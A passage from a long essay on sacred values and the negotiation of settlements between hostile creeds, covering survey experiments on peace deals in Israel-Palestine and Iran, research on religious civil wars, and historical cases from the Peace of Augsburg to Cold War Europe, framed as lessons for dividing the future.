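| Joint impossibility | Living under another's creed is worse than being unable to impose one's own | Every demand for the whole |
| Estlund's standard | The standard is true | Her view, as a source of objections to the terms |
| Self-defence | The injuries that both sides recognise are the ones that justify force | Persons, while they threaten others |

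Three of the answers (symmetry, choice without knowing one's creed, and joint impossibility) justify only refusing a demand. Estlund's answer goes further, because it lets the others disregard any objection that rests on the theocrat's doctrine. But he points out that nobody is reasonable all the time, and that whether an objection counts depends on its grounds, whichever group raises it. So the others may ignore the theocrat when she complains that the constitution permits heresy, but must listen when she complains that a court denied her a fair trial. Only the conduct test and self-defence can justify acting against her as a person, and both depend on what she has done or is about to do.

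Bayle did not separate these when he wrote about Catholics. He thought the state should leave their persons and property alone, and let them worship in private and bring up their children in their faith. But he would have kept them out of political office, because their church would not tolerate any other if it were the strongest. What had just happened in France was good evidence for this. Self-defence could have justified taking power away from Catholics who were planning to use it against Protestants. But his rule also excluded Catholics who had never threatened anyone, even though, by his own reasoning about atheists, a person's creed is weak evidence of how they will behave. He exempted only the king, although the king could have done more damage than any other Catholic.

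## How firm refusals to compromise are: experiments and civil wars

A vow never to compromise, like a creed, may be weak evidence of how people will behave. In a 2009 interview quoted in *What Sustains Wars*, Ramadan Shallah, who led Palestinian Islamic Jihad, told the anthropologist Scott Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod that he would "never, ever" accept a state of Israel. He may have meant it, but a leader who was bluffing to get a larger share would have said the same thing.

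One way to tell a firm refusal from a bargaining tactic is to improve the offer. Someone holding out for better terms should become more willing to compromise as the terms improve.

### Trades that people refuse to consider

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied why some offers make people angry. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that its members won't compare it with ordinary goods or trade it for them. A "taboo" trade-off sets a sacred value against something like money, while a "tragic" one sets two sacred values against each other.

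In one experiment, 228 people read about a hospital manager. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had one liver and two dying boys. In the taboo version, participants' outrage averaged 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7 if he thought for a long time and chose the equipment and salaries, but only 1.5 if he saved the boy at once. It averaged about 3.4 if he saved the boy after long thought, so people held it against him that he had weighed the boy's life against money at all. In the tragic version, they thought better of him for taking his time.

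This gives political leaders a reason to refuse quickly and in public. A leader who is seen considering an offer for a holy city may lose support even if she turns it down. Her refusal may therefore be a bargaining stance, even though her followers' refusal is sincere.

Tetlock and colleagues note that what people declare sacred may not match what they choose when they have to give something up for it. People also differ about what is sacred. In another of their experiments, selling votes or body organs outraged the liberals, conservatives and socialists but hardly bothered the libertarians. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo trade-off once somebody redescribes it as routine or tragic.

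*Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) adds that most of this research involved low stakes. When the stakes are high, people have to become less deferential to sacred values, because nobody can make unlimited sacrifices for every sacred cause. That is surely true of a society's budget, but some groups have refused large sums. Atran and Axelrod (2008), in *Reframing Sacred Values*, cite the Lakota Sioux, who are poor and have turned down hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for the Black Hills.

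### Peace deals with and without money

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how people in the West Bank and Gaza responded to improved offers of compromise. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises being studied. The researchers classed people as "moral absolutists" if they also ruled out a compromise however much their own people would gain from it. Among the settlers, 46 per cent were absolutists about the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54 per cent were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, as were some 80 per cent of the refugees about the right of return alone.

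Each person read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. The basic version contained a painful compromise. The "sweetened" version added money or a promise of peace and prosperity. In the "symbolic" version, the other side instead gave up something it held sacred, a concession meant to bring no material benefit. The researchers ran two such experiments with each group.

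| Who was asked | Compromise in every version | Sweetener | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | $1 billion a year to Palestine for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises |
| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year to each family for 10 years | Israel renounces its sacred right to the West Bank |
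| Settlers | Give up 99% of the West Bank | $1 billion a year to Israel for 100 years | Palestinians renounce the right of return |
| Settlers | Recognise the right of return as legitimate, but admit no refugees | Peace and prosperity | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
| Refugees | Give up the right of return | $1 billion a year to Palestine for 100 years | Israel renounces its sacred right to the West Bank |
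| Refugees | Recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and settle only in Palestine | Peace and prosperity | Israel recognises the right of return as historically legitimate |

The researchers asked people how angry and disgusted the deal made them, and how much they expected their own side to support violence against it. They also asked the refugees whether they would feel joy on hearing of a suicide attack.

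The sweetener reduced anger and support for violence among students and settlers who were not absolutists, as bargaining theory predicts, but increased both among absolutists in all three groups. Adding money made the deal worse for about half of these students and settlers, although Fearon thought it could usually solve the problem of a good that can't be divided.

The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on absolutists. It roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that a refugee would feel joy at a suicide attack. It cut the odds that a settler would intensely support violence by three quarters. The results for violence were less consistent than those for anger. Ginges and colleagues report no fall in the students' support for violence, and the fall in the settlers' average support was only borderline statistically significant.

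A symbolic concession didn't make people more confident that the deal would succeed, which suggests that it doesn't work by signaling that the other side will keep its word. Bluffing also doesn't explain the reaction to money very well, since a person who wants a higher price has no obvious reason to be angrier when offered one.

Still, the experiments measured feelings about imaginary deals. An absolutist who was less angry about the symbolic version had not agreed to it. The table also shows that symbolic concessions can be very hard for the side making them. Israeli recognition of the right of return, meant to placate refugees, was the painful compromise in one of the deals shown to settlers. Recognising the Jewish people's right would likewise please settlers and enrage many Palestinian students. These gestures cost no money, but each side may be asking the other to give up what it holds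 sacred.

### Iran's nuclear programme

Iran's nuclear programme is a more recent dispute than Jerusalem. Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009), in *Emerging sacred values*, surveyed 75 Iranians and found that an offer of $40 billion backfired among the eight who thought Iran should never give up the programme. That group was too small for the result to mean much on its own.

The larger study, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010), surveyed 1,997 Iranians online. Most were men with degrees, and more than 40% lived abroad. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both surrender their nuclear facilities to the United Nations. Other versions added either $40 billion for Iran or a threat of more sanctions if it refused.

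Of the 1,418 people who answered about nuclear energy, 14 per cent held the programme sacred. Both the money and the threat reduced their approval of the deal and increased the anger they predicted. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for suspicion that the deal was a trick. Everyone else reacted to the three versions in much the same way, so the money didn't raise their approval either.

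Another 579 people answered the same questions about nuclear weapons. About the same share, 13 per cent, held the weapons programme sacred, but neither money nor threats backfired among them, so people who call something sacred do not necessarily resent an offer for it. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that Iranians connect nuclear energy more closely than nuclear weapons with sovereignty and religious duty. But only 75 people held the weapons programme sacred, and when tested directly, the difference in backfire between energy and weapons fell just short of significance for anger and well short for approval.

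The three studies share several authors, so they support one another less than studies by separate teams would. Hanselmann and Tanner tested part of the underlying psychology at the University of Zurich in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*. They argued that sacred values can make a decision easier, because a person who rules out a trade has nothing to weigh. In their two experiments, as they had expected, the difficulty of a choice and the bad feelings it caused followed different patterns. This supports the idea that people treat taboo offers differently from hard choices, but the experiments didn't test whether money makes a peace deal less acceptable.

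### Religious demands in civil wars

Svensson (2012), in *Ending holy wars*, asks when religion prevents the peaceful settlement of civil wars. The study covers every pairing of a government with a rebel group it fought in the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's records for 1989 to 2003. Pairs were significantly less likely to end their war by negotiation if either side explicitly based its demands on a religious tradition. Whether the two sides belonged to different religions made no difference.

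That contrast supports judging parties by their demands rather than their creeds. A Muslim government and Christian rebels fighting over oil revenue can settle about as easily as anyone else, but two Muslim parties may find it very hard to settle if one demands a state under divine law.

Later research has concentrated on Islamist demands. Desirée Nilsson and Isak Svensson, in *The Intractability of Islamist Insurgencies* (2021), found that civil wars in which rebels made such demands were more likely to recur. They suggested that Islamist rebels' ties to movements abroad leave governments unsure how strong the rebels are. If so, what looks like an unshakeable refusal to compromise is partly Fearon's problem of private information.

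None of this proves that religious demands make wars last longer. Rebels who already expect no deal lose little by making absolute demands, and may attract recruits and foreign money by doing so. Monica Duffy Toft, in *Getting Religion?* (2007), argued that leaders whose position is threatened try to appear more pious than their rivals. A government may also refuse to talk to rebels it calls religious extremists, which makes it look as if the rebels refused to settle. The data also contain only disputes that became wars. If religious disputes often end peacefully, the ones that became wars may be unusually hard to settle.

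Long wars can themselves make a cause sacred. People who have lost children in a war over land may find it unbearable to discuss what the land is worth. Statisticians can compare wars of similar length and intensity, but they can't randomly assign religious demands the way Ginges and colleagues assigned versions of a deal.

Some religious wars do end in a division. Sudan's government imposed Islamic law in 1983, and its war with rebels in the largely non-Muslim south lasted until 2005. The peace agreement kept Islamic law in the north, exempted the south and promised southerners a vote on independence, which they chose in 2011. The government's religious demand turned out to be compatible with a smaller territory. (South Sudan soon had a civil war of its own.)

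### Are sacred places indivisible?

The political scientist Ron Hassner thinks that some refusals reflect how believers understand sacred places. In *To Halve and to Hold* (2003), he describes such places as coherent wholes with fixed boundaries and no substitutes. To believers, half a temple is not worth half as much as the whole, and neither a neighboring site nor a payment can replace it. Negotiators then have nothing to divide between rival claimants, as at the Temple Mount.

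Stacie Goddard, in *Uncommon Ground* (2006), argues that political leaders make territory indivisible by the way they justify their claims to it. The arguments they choose to win supporters can commit them to a position from which they can't recognise any part of the other side's claim as legitimate. Her example is Ulster. She thinks the political struggle over Irish self-rule made it indivisible, and that this was not inevitable. On her account, it may be a mistake to ask whether a refusal is a fixed value or a bargaining stance, since a leader can adopt a stance and gradually become unable to abandon it.

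Iran's nuclear programme fits Goddard's account better, because it is not tied to an ancient holy site and the government had long defended it as an inalienable right. Jerusalem seems to fit Hassner's account better, but a place can be holy to several groups without each of them demanding sole control. Six Christian churches share the city's Church of the Holy Sepulchre under rules that date back to the Ottoman Empire, although their monks occasionally fight.

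Hassner's and Goddard's accounts are closer in practice than they sound. In *War on Sacred Grounds* (2009), Hassner gives religious authorities some power to reinterpret what a site requires. After Israel captured the Temple Mount in 1967, its chief rabbis forbade Jews to enter it, on the grounds that they might defile it. The ruling helped prevent a confrontation with Muslims without conceding anything about the site's holiness. But if Hassner is right, negotiators who want to loosen a refusal need clergy whom believers trust to interpret the tradition, whereas on Goddard's view politicians might loosen it by justifying their claims differently.

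### Apologies, recognition and wording

People sometimes accept money they would otherwise refuse once the payer has acknowledged a wrong. In 1951 the new state of Israel badly needed funds, but it would not discuss payments from West Germany until Germany publicly expressed contrition for the murder of European Jews. Atran and Axelrod describe Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's statement that September as half-hearted, since he claimed that most Germans had abhorred the crimes, but it was enough for talks to begin.

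An apology that sounds insincere can fail completely. When US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld apologised in 2004 for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, he blamed a few soldiers and called their conduct un-American. Much of the Arab and Muslim world dismissed the apology.

Leaders also want more than an apology or recognition. In 2007 Atran, Axelrod and a colleague put similar deals to Israeli and Palestinian leaders. Musa Abu Marzouk of Hamas rejected a deal without a right of return, and rejected it more emphatically when it came with American aid. He thought an apology important, "but only as a beginning", because Palestinians had lost houses and land. Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, said he could consider a Palestinian state if all the main factions recognised the Jewish people's right to one, but he also wanted new textbooks and a border that kept missiles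 out of range of the airport. For both men, an apology or recognition would open a negotiation over material things, while a bribe would have prevented one.

Rewording can also help. The United States had promised to accept only Japan's unconditional surrender in the Second World War, while Japan insisted on keeping its emperor. The Americans let him keep his title and went on calling the surrender unconditional. Vague terms would be riskier in an unbreakable settlement over galaxies. Human governments can leave a phrase unexplained for decades, but a system that enforces a settlement automatically has to apply one meaning, and a party that understood the phrase differently may find out only when it can no longer change the terms.

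Many people with sacred values might find it easier to divide the future than to divide Jerusalem. Their values often concern one city, one people or one way of life, and almost all of the 20 billion galaxies contain none of these. Each group could have everything it holds sacred, unless another group claimed the same thing, and the parties could divide the rest as an ordinary resource.

Someone who holds that no world anywhere may reject her faith might hate her opponents less, and accept a smaller share, if they apologised for past persecution and honoured her prophets. But if she believes her promised age begins only when everybody has converted, an apology brings it no closer. Researchers have asked people about land, a city and a nuclear programme, all of which a government could hand over. These studies don't show how she would respond to an offer of a million galaxies of her own, which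 she has had no reason yet to consider.

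## Settlements between hostile creeds in history

Several rulers have divided an empire or a continent between groups that each thought the other's way of life was evil. These settlements divided far less than galaxies, but they show how people behaved when they had to live with a division, which surveys about imaginary deals cannot show.

Rawls asked whether a peace of this kind was a modus vivendi, which each side keeps only because it can't do better for now. His example in *Political Liberalism* was sixteenth-century toleration between Catholics and Protestants. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so he thought either side would have ended toleration once it had the power. A peace based on principle should survive a change in the balance of power. That balance changed in the Holy Roman Empire, in France, in the United States before its Civil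 War and in Cold War Europe, with very different results.

### The Holy Roman Empire, 1555 to 1806

The Holy Roman Empire consisted of hundreds of princes, bishops and cities under an elected emperor. By 1555 its Catholics and Lutherans had fought two wars in ten years. Luther had called the pope the Antichrist, and the pope had condemned Luther as a heretic. Ordinary people also had practical reasons to fear a neighbour's heresy. In *Divided by Faith* (2007), the historian Benjamin Kaplan writes that every town and village saw itself as a small Christian body. According to Peter Steinfels's account of the book, excerpted in History News Network's *Benjamin J. Kaplan*, people thought God's anger could bring flood or famine on the whole community.

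The delegates who met at Augsburg in 1555 decided not to settle the religious question. They postponed it, according to the translation in the University of Oregon's *Resolution of the Imperial Diet of Augsburg, 1555*, because they saw no way to resolve it in so little time. Instead they promised not to fight over religion until the churches reunited, and to keep the promise even if that never happened. Each prince could make his territory Catholic or Lutheran, and nobody could lure away another prince's subjects. People who disagreed with their prince could sell their property, pay the customary dues and leave with their families. (Cities that already had both churches had to keep both.)

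*The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, in German History in Documents and Images, "altogether excluded" followers of every other religion. This caused the signatories little trouble while the outsiders were mainly Anabaptists, who had no prince to protect them. But in the 1560s the Elector Palatine, one of the seven princes who chose the emperor, became a Calvinist, and others followed. The Calvinists claimed that the peace covered them too, but many Catholics and Lutherans disagreed.

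The delegates also failed to agree on what should happen if a bishop who ruled a territory became a Protestant. Ferdinand, who presided on behalf of his brother, Emperor Charles V, decreed that the bishop would have to resign, and many Protestants never accepted this. Three of the seven electors who chose the emperor were archbishops and three of the other four were Protestants, so a single archbishop's conversion could give Protestants a majority. When the archbishop of Cologne converted and tried to keep his lands, Catholic forces fought him and his allies from 1583 to 1588 and kept the territory Catholic.

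The peace still lasted 63 years. By 1608 Protestants no longer trusted majority votes in the Diet, the Empire's assembly, where Catholics outnumbered them, and the two sides soon formed rival military leagues. In 1609 Protestant leaders in Bohemia got Emperor Rudolf II to promise free worship, according to CCEL's *Westphalia, Peace of*. A dispute over that promise led to a revolt in 1618 and then to the Thirty Years' War, which killed between 4.5 and 8 million people. In 1629, when the Catholics were winning, Emperor Ferdinand II ordered Protestants to return all the church land they had taken since 1552, saying he was only enforcing the peace of 1555. The peace failed Rawls's test because the side that became stronger imposed its own reading of the terms.

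### What the negotiators changed in 1648

The Peace of Westphalia kept the terms of 1555 but made them much harder to exploit. Church property went back to whoever had held it on 1 January 1624. The date was a compromise between the Protestants, who had wanted one before their defeats, and the emperor, who had wanted a later one. Nobody had to decide whose religion was true in order to apply it. People who had worshipped openly in 1624 could continue. Others could pray at home, attend services nearby and have their children taught in their own faith. Rulers could still make them leave, but had to give three years' notice, according to Schmidt in *The Peace of Westphalia as fundamental law of the complementary Empire-State*.

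The reference year meant that a ruler who changed his religion could no longer change his territory's religion too. In 1697 the Elector of Saxony converted to Catholicism to become king of Poland. Under the terms of 1555 he could have ordered the Saxons to convert or emigrate, but they stayed Lutheran.

A majority in the Diet could no longer decide religious questions. Catholics and Protestants debated them separately, and nothing passed unless both bodies agreed. The negotiators admitted the Calvinists but again excluded every other faith. They also expected objections from Rome. The treaty voids any protest by anyone, "be he clergyman or layman", inside or outside the Empire (translation by German History in Documents and Images). Pope Innocent X declared the religious articles null, but the Catholic princes kept the peace.

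The courts enforced much of the settlement. Schmidt counts 26 judges at the Empire's chamber court for the Catholics and the emperor, and 24 for the Protestants. Every signatory had a duty to help an injured party once peaceful remedies had failed, and France and Sweden were among the guarantors. France never invoked its guarantee. The two religious bodies rarely resorted to separate debate, and usually settled disputes beforehand, because either side could have used it to paralyse the Empire.

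The Habsburgs, the emperor's family, had to tolerate Protestants in only two parts of their own lands, Silesia and Lower Austria. Other rulers sometimes broke the rules. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg expelled more than 20,000 Protestants, treating them as rebels and giving those without property eight days to leave. Protestant states objected, and Prussia took most of the refugees, but nobody went to war. The peace lasted until the Empire collapsed under pressure from Napoleon in 1806.

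### France, 1598 to 1685

Catholics and Huguenots, as French Calvinists were called, fought eight civil wars in France between 1562 and 1598. Both sides lived under one crown, so the country could not be divided among independent princes. Catholic preachers described heresy as an infection in the body of the kingdom, and Huguenots thought the Mass was idolatry. In 1572 the king had Huguenot leaders killed in Paris, and Catholic mobs then murdered thousands of other Huguenots.

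Henry IV had been a Huguenot but became a Catholic in 1593 to secure his throne. His Edict of Nantes (1598) gave Huguenots freedom of conscience everywhere and public worship in certain places, though not in Paris. It opened public offices to them and let courts with judges from both religions hear their cases. Huguenots had first obtained such courts in the 1570s, as Renick (2009) notes in a review of Kaplan's book. Henry called the edict perpetual and irrevocable, but in its preamble he regretted that God had not yet allowed the French to worship in a single form.

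In separate documents, Henry let the Huguenots hold dozens of fortified towns, at first for eight years, and agreed to pay many of the garrisons. This was a practical answer to the problem of commitment, because a later king who wanted to break the edict might have to fight Huguenots who had walls and soldiers.

The walls and soldiers also made the Huguenots a military power that could defy the king or ally with his enemies. A Catholic zealot murdered Henry in 1610. Henry's son, Louis XIII, later restored Catholic worship by force in Béarn, a Protestant territory in the south-west, and Huguenots elsewhere rebelled. In 1627 Louis's minister Cardinal Richelieu besieged their strongest port, La Rochelle. By the time it surrendered a year later, most of its people had starved to death or fled. In 1629 the king took away the remaining fortified towns but left the Huguenots their churches.

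From then on, the Huguenots depended on the king's word, which protected them for about thirty years. They stayed loyal during a series of revolts around 1650, and Louis XIV thanked them for it. But his officials later treated everything the edict did not expressly allow as forbidden. They demolished churches and abolished the mixed courts. From 1681 they lodged soldiers in Protestant homes and let them bully the families into converting. In October 1685 Louis revoked the edict, on the grounds that most Huguenots had become Catholics and no longer needed it. He banished the ministers who would not convert and forbade other Huguenots to leave, but some 200,000 escaped.

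The Huguenots' position had been difficult from the start, because any forts strong enough to protect them also frightened the king, who attacked them for that reason. Without forts, they were safe only as long as he chose not to persecute them. Keeping their fortified towns might not have saved them, since the royal army was growing quickly, but losing the towns removed the only guarantee that didn't depend on the king's goodwill.

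### The United States, 1820 to 1861

In 1820 Congress agreed to admit Missouri as a slave state but banned slavery in the rest of the land north of latitude 36°30′ that the United States had bought from France. Under the same agreement, Maine entered as a free state, so the two sides had equal votes in the Senate and each could block the other's laws. This balance was the main means of enforcing the agreement. Congress gave no say in it to enslaved people, who numbered about 1.5 million in 1820 and nearly 4 million in 1860, or to the Native American nations who lived on much of the land.

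Opinion on slavery hardened while the settlement was in force. In 1820 many southern politicians still described slavery as an evil they had inherited, but in 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina called it "a positive good". By then northern abolitionists were denouncing it as a sin that the country must end at once.

The line covered only the land bought from France. Between 1846 and 1848 the United States conquered more than half a million square miles of Mexico, and Congress had to decide again where slavery would be legal. The House voted to ban it throughout the new territory, but the Senate refused. In 1850 Congress admitted California as a free state, which ended the balance in the Senate, and let settlers decide in most of the rest. In return, the South got a much stronger law for recovering runaway slaves.

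The Fugitive Slave Act required people in free states to take part in slavery. A federal commissioner earned $10 if he sent an accused person south and $5 if he did not. The accused had no jury and could not testify. Marshals could order bystanders to help them, and anyone who hid a fugitive risked six months in prison and a fine of $1,000.

Before this, someone in Boston could think of slavery as Georgia's affair. In 1854 soldiers marched a fugitive named Anthony Burns through the city to a ship bound for Virginia, while tens of thousands of people watched. Amos Lawrence, a rich textile merchant, wrote that he and his friends had gone to bed conservative Whigs and woken up "stark mad Abolitionists". Slaveholders regarded the return of fugitives as a condition of union, and when South Carolina seceded in 1860, its declaration listed the northern states that had obstructed it. Keeping to its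 own territory could not get either side what it thought the other owed it.

The Kansas-Nebraska Act, which Lincoln had attacked as a betrayal of the 1820 agreement, reopened the question of slavery on the free side of the line. Armed settlers for and against slavery rushed into Kansas, set up rival governments and killed dozens of people. In 1857 the Supreme Court ruled in the Dred Scott case that Congress had never had the power to ban slavery in the territories.

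Expansion was so damaging because a rule that assigns future land in advance gives each side a reason to conquer more of the land it would get. In December 1860, in a last attempt to revive the division, Senator John Crittenden proposed extending the old line to the Pacific and applying it to any territory the country acquired later. President-elect Lincoln told Republicans to refuse, and predicted in a private letter that within a year the South would demand Cuba as a condition of staying in the Union.

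The free states were also growing faster. By 1860 they had about 19 million people, while the slave states had 12 million, a third of them slaves. Southern leaders feared what a hostile majority would do later, much as a declining state does in Powell's model. Eleven states seceded while their leaders thought they could still win.

### Europe in the Cold War

The Soviet Union and its opponents each thought the other had a totalizing view. In 1919 Lenin told his party that the Soviet republic could not coexist with imperialist states for long, and that one or the other would triumph. NSC-68, an American policy paper of 1950, described the Soviet Union as driven by "a new fanatic faith" and determined to rule the world.

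They nevertheless divided Europe. In October 1944 Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin wrote down percentages of influence, giving the Soviet Union 90 per cent in Romania and Britain 90 per cent in Greece. Most of the border was then set where the armies that defeated Germany stopped. Western governments condemned the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 but sent no troops. The Hungarians and Czechs suffered under a peace they had never agreed to.

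Nuclear weapons enforced the division by making war ruinous for both sides, and they also affected Soviet doctrine. In 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that war with capitalist countries was no longer inevitable and called for peaceful coexistence. He still expected communism to replace capitalism everywhere, but through competition and revolution. In Nozick's terms, he had moved some way from imperialistic towards missionary utopianism, although he sent tanks into Budapest later that year.

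No comparable line existed outside Europe. As colonies became independent, both powers competed for their allegiance, and millions died in Korea, Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan. The powers came closest to nuclear war in 1962 over Cuba, which had recently changed sides. New states affected this settlement much as new territory had affected the American one, except that the European border held while fighting continued elsewhere.

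In 1975 the United States, Canada and 33 European states, including the Soviet Union, signed the Helsinki Final Act. Soviet leaders wanted the West to accept the borders of 1945, and obtained a promise not to change borders by force. In return, they promised to respect freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and to make it easier for families to reunite and for people to travel. The act wasn't a treaty, and nobody could enforce it. Many Western critics thought their governments had legitimized Soviet rule in exchange for mere promises.

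But Soviet newspapers printed the text, and in 1976 a group of dissidents in Moscow began to report violations of it. A similar movement, Charter 77, started in Czechoslovakia. By 1982 the Soviet authorities had imprisoned or exiled most of the Moscow group, which then disbanded. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the promises still helped to bring down communist rule, because they gave dissidents and foreign governments a standard that Soviet leaders had themselves accepted. Economic failure and Mikhail Gorbachev's decision not to use force probably mattered more, and it is hard to say how much difference the promises made.

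The right to leave is one of the mildest minimum rights, but it was especially dangerous to the communist states, and East Germany could not survive once its citizens had it. Nearly three million people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. When Hungary let East Germans cross into Austria in September 1989, thousands went, and the wall opened two months later.

### How long each settlement held

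| Settlement | Years it held | What enforced it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augsburg | 63 | Princes' armies and divided courts | Disputed terms, excluded Calvinists and a revolt in Bohemia |
| Westphalia | 158 | Princes' armies, balanced courts and vetoes | Outside conquest |
| Nantes | 87 | Huguenot forts until 1629, then the king's word | The king revoked it |
| The 1820 line | 34 | Equal votes in the Senate | New territory, then repeal |
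| Divided Europe | 44 | Armies and nuclear weapons | Communist governments fell |

How long a settlement lasted is a poor measure of its success on its own. A quicker end to the American settlement might have freed people sooner, and the Huguenots would have welcomed another century under theirs. But the figures are evidence against the idea that hostile creeds can't share a country for long. Even the peace of 1555, which historians often treat as a failure, outlived most of the people who made it. *Augsburg, Religious Peace of (1555)*, an encyclopedia entry, argues that the peace was what it claimed to be, a temporary agreement meant to last until a religious settlement, which was never reached.

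### Did doctrine soften first?

In the Holy Roman Empire, peace came long before Catholic doctrine changed. Innocent X rejected the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, and the Church did not declare a general right to religious freedom until 1965. By then, Catholics and Protestants had lived under the same courts for generations.

Kaplan found the same order in everyday life. People who thought toleration was wrong still practised it, because they had neighbours, customers and relatives of the other faith. The English Puritan Daniel Cawdrey expressed a common view when he called toleration "the last and most desperate design of the Antichrist". Yet Renick describes couples in the Dutch province of Friesland who agreed to baptise their sons as Calvinists and their daughters as Catholics, or the other way round. In 1677 the city of Utrecht made mixed couples promise before the wedding not to interfere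 with each other's religion.

At Biberach in southern Germany, Catholics and Lutherans have shared a church almost continuously since 1548, because neither side would give it up or could force the other out. In Times Higher Education's *Enduring efforts to embrace dissenters* (2007), the historian Diarmaid MacCulloch describes their timetable and a clock with a face for each end of the building, which kept both congregations to their allotted times. The two sides remained hostile despite sharing the church. In 1607 a Catholic priest disrupted Lutheran services there two days in a row, and members of the congregation beat him badly.

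Kaplan also denies that such arrangements led steadily to modern freedom, and thinks toleration declined between about 1550 and 1750. MacCulloch admires the book but is wary of its suggestion that older forms of toleration offer alternatives to ours. Two creeds that make peace with each other can still agree to persecute the same people. MacCulloch, writing as a gay man, notes that religions may have learned to put up with one another but have yet to show they can extend this to sexual difference.

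The United States is the main counterexample to the hope that living under a settlement will soften people's views. Southern opinion hardened as cotton made slavery more profitable, and every new territory gave both sides another reason to defend their principles in public. In the Holy Roman Empire after 1648, by contrast, neither religion could gain much land by converting a prince or winning a vote. Removing that incentive may have done more for peace than anything either side learned about the other. In the Cold War, Khrushchev revised Soviet doctrine before the Helsinki Accords, but after both sides had acquired hydrogen bombs.

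### Exhaustion, strong states and competition

Exhaustion explains why hostile creeds make peace better than it explains why later generations keep it. The usual explanation of toleration, as Cato Unbound summarises it, is that Europeans fought until they were exhausted and then looked for a way to stop. Exhaustion surely helped in 1598 and 1648, and in the bargaining model it makes both sides expect more harm from the next war. But French kings had issued peace edicts after most of the earlier civil wars, and those edicts failed within a few years although the country was already worn out. The American settlement of 1820 followed no war over slavery, and restraint in the Cold War rested more on fear of a future war than on memories of a past one.

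The economic historians Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama (2019) offer another explanation in *Toleration, Persecution, and State Capacity*, the opening chapter of their book *Persecution and Toleration*. They start with the weakness of medieval rulers, who collected few taxes directly and relied on the clergy to make their rule seem legitimate. In return, the rulers enforced religious conformity and governed through "identity rules", which treated people differently according to their religion or rank. This let them avoid building a better administration, so they stayed weak.

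After 1500, war became more expensive, so rulers needed more tax, and uniform laws made it easier to collect. The Reformation also made it harder for rulers to rely on one church, because many taxpayers now belonged to another. Johnson and Koyama argue that rulers gradually replaced identity rules, which treated people differently according to their religion or other group, with general ones, and that this did more to make religious freedom possible than the writings of Bayle or Locke. They ask why earlier arguments for toleration, some as old as the fourth century, had so little effect.

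They call the older arrangement conditional toleration, and it looks much like a share-based settlement. Each group had its own rules and authorities, but its members had little freedom within it. In Barcelona in 1280, the Jewish community's assembly condemned a young man to death for criticising Judaism. The assembly had no means of executing him, so the Christian state did. Anyone who enforces a division of territory might have to decide whether to carry out sentences like that.

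France fits this explanation poorly. Louis XIV had one of the strongest states in Europe when he revoked the Edict of Nantes, while the far weaker Empire protected its Protestants through the courts for another 120 years. Johnson and Koyama anticipate part of this objection by saying that state-building often led to expulsions and massacres, and began to support freedom reliably only after about 1700. They could add that the Empire offered three churches conditional toleration, not religious liberty. These are fair replies, but relief a century later was little use to the Huguenots of 1685. The strength that lets a state protect everyone equally also lets it persecute more thoroughly.

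A critic in Cato Unbound's *Realizing Religious Liberty* (2019) suggests that competition among princes, churches and cities led rulers to change their rules. The reception of refugees supports this. Within weeks of the revocation, the Elector of Brandenburg invited Huguenots to settle in his lands, and about 20,000 came with their skills and savings. His grandson took in most of the Salzburg Protestants for similar reasons. Such competition helps only people who can leave, and Louis had closed the border to try to keep the Huguenots in.

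### From modus vivendi to principle

Rawls thought that a modus vivendi could become principled in stages. People first accept some rules because the alternative is endless conflict. They grow loyal to the rules if the rules work, and only later find reasons in their own religion or philosophy to support them. Most people can do this because they have never worked out everything their creed implies about politics.

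Westphalia fits this account best. By the eighteenth century, according to Schmidt, German writers were praising the treaty as the most sacred of laws, and the jurist Johann Jacob Moser counted religious freedom among the basic rights of Germans. They were loyal to a particular law that protected three churches, and it took much longer for people to apply the principle to everyone. The peace also lasted partly because most princes were too weak to overturn it, so we can't tell how many would have kept it if they had been stronger.

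Augsburg and Nantes each seem to have remained a modus vivendi, at least among the people with the power to end them. The American settlement moved in the opposite direction from Rawls's stages, since both sides became less willing to compromise on principle. There is reason not to wish it had become principled, because northerners sincerely loyal to the Missouri Compromise line of 1820 would have accepted slavery south of it for good.

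Cold War Europe is harder to classify. Western armies did not march east when Soviet power failed, which suggests that the West's commitment to the borders was more than tactical, but they also had no need to, because one country after another was leaving the Soviet bloc on its own. The settlement ended because the Soviet side no longer believed in what it had been defending. Gorbachev had already told the United Nations that every nation should be free to choose its own system.

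### What these cases can't tell us about dividing the future

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of exhaustion, good drafting, strong courts and luck. They also come from societies that had a lot in common. Catholics and Lutherans read the same Bible and hoped to reunite, so a promise to keep the peace until they did made sense to both. People whose views offer no common hope might find it harder to agree on even a temporary peace.

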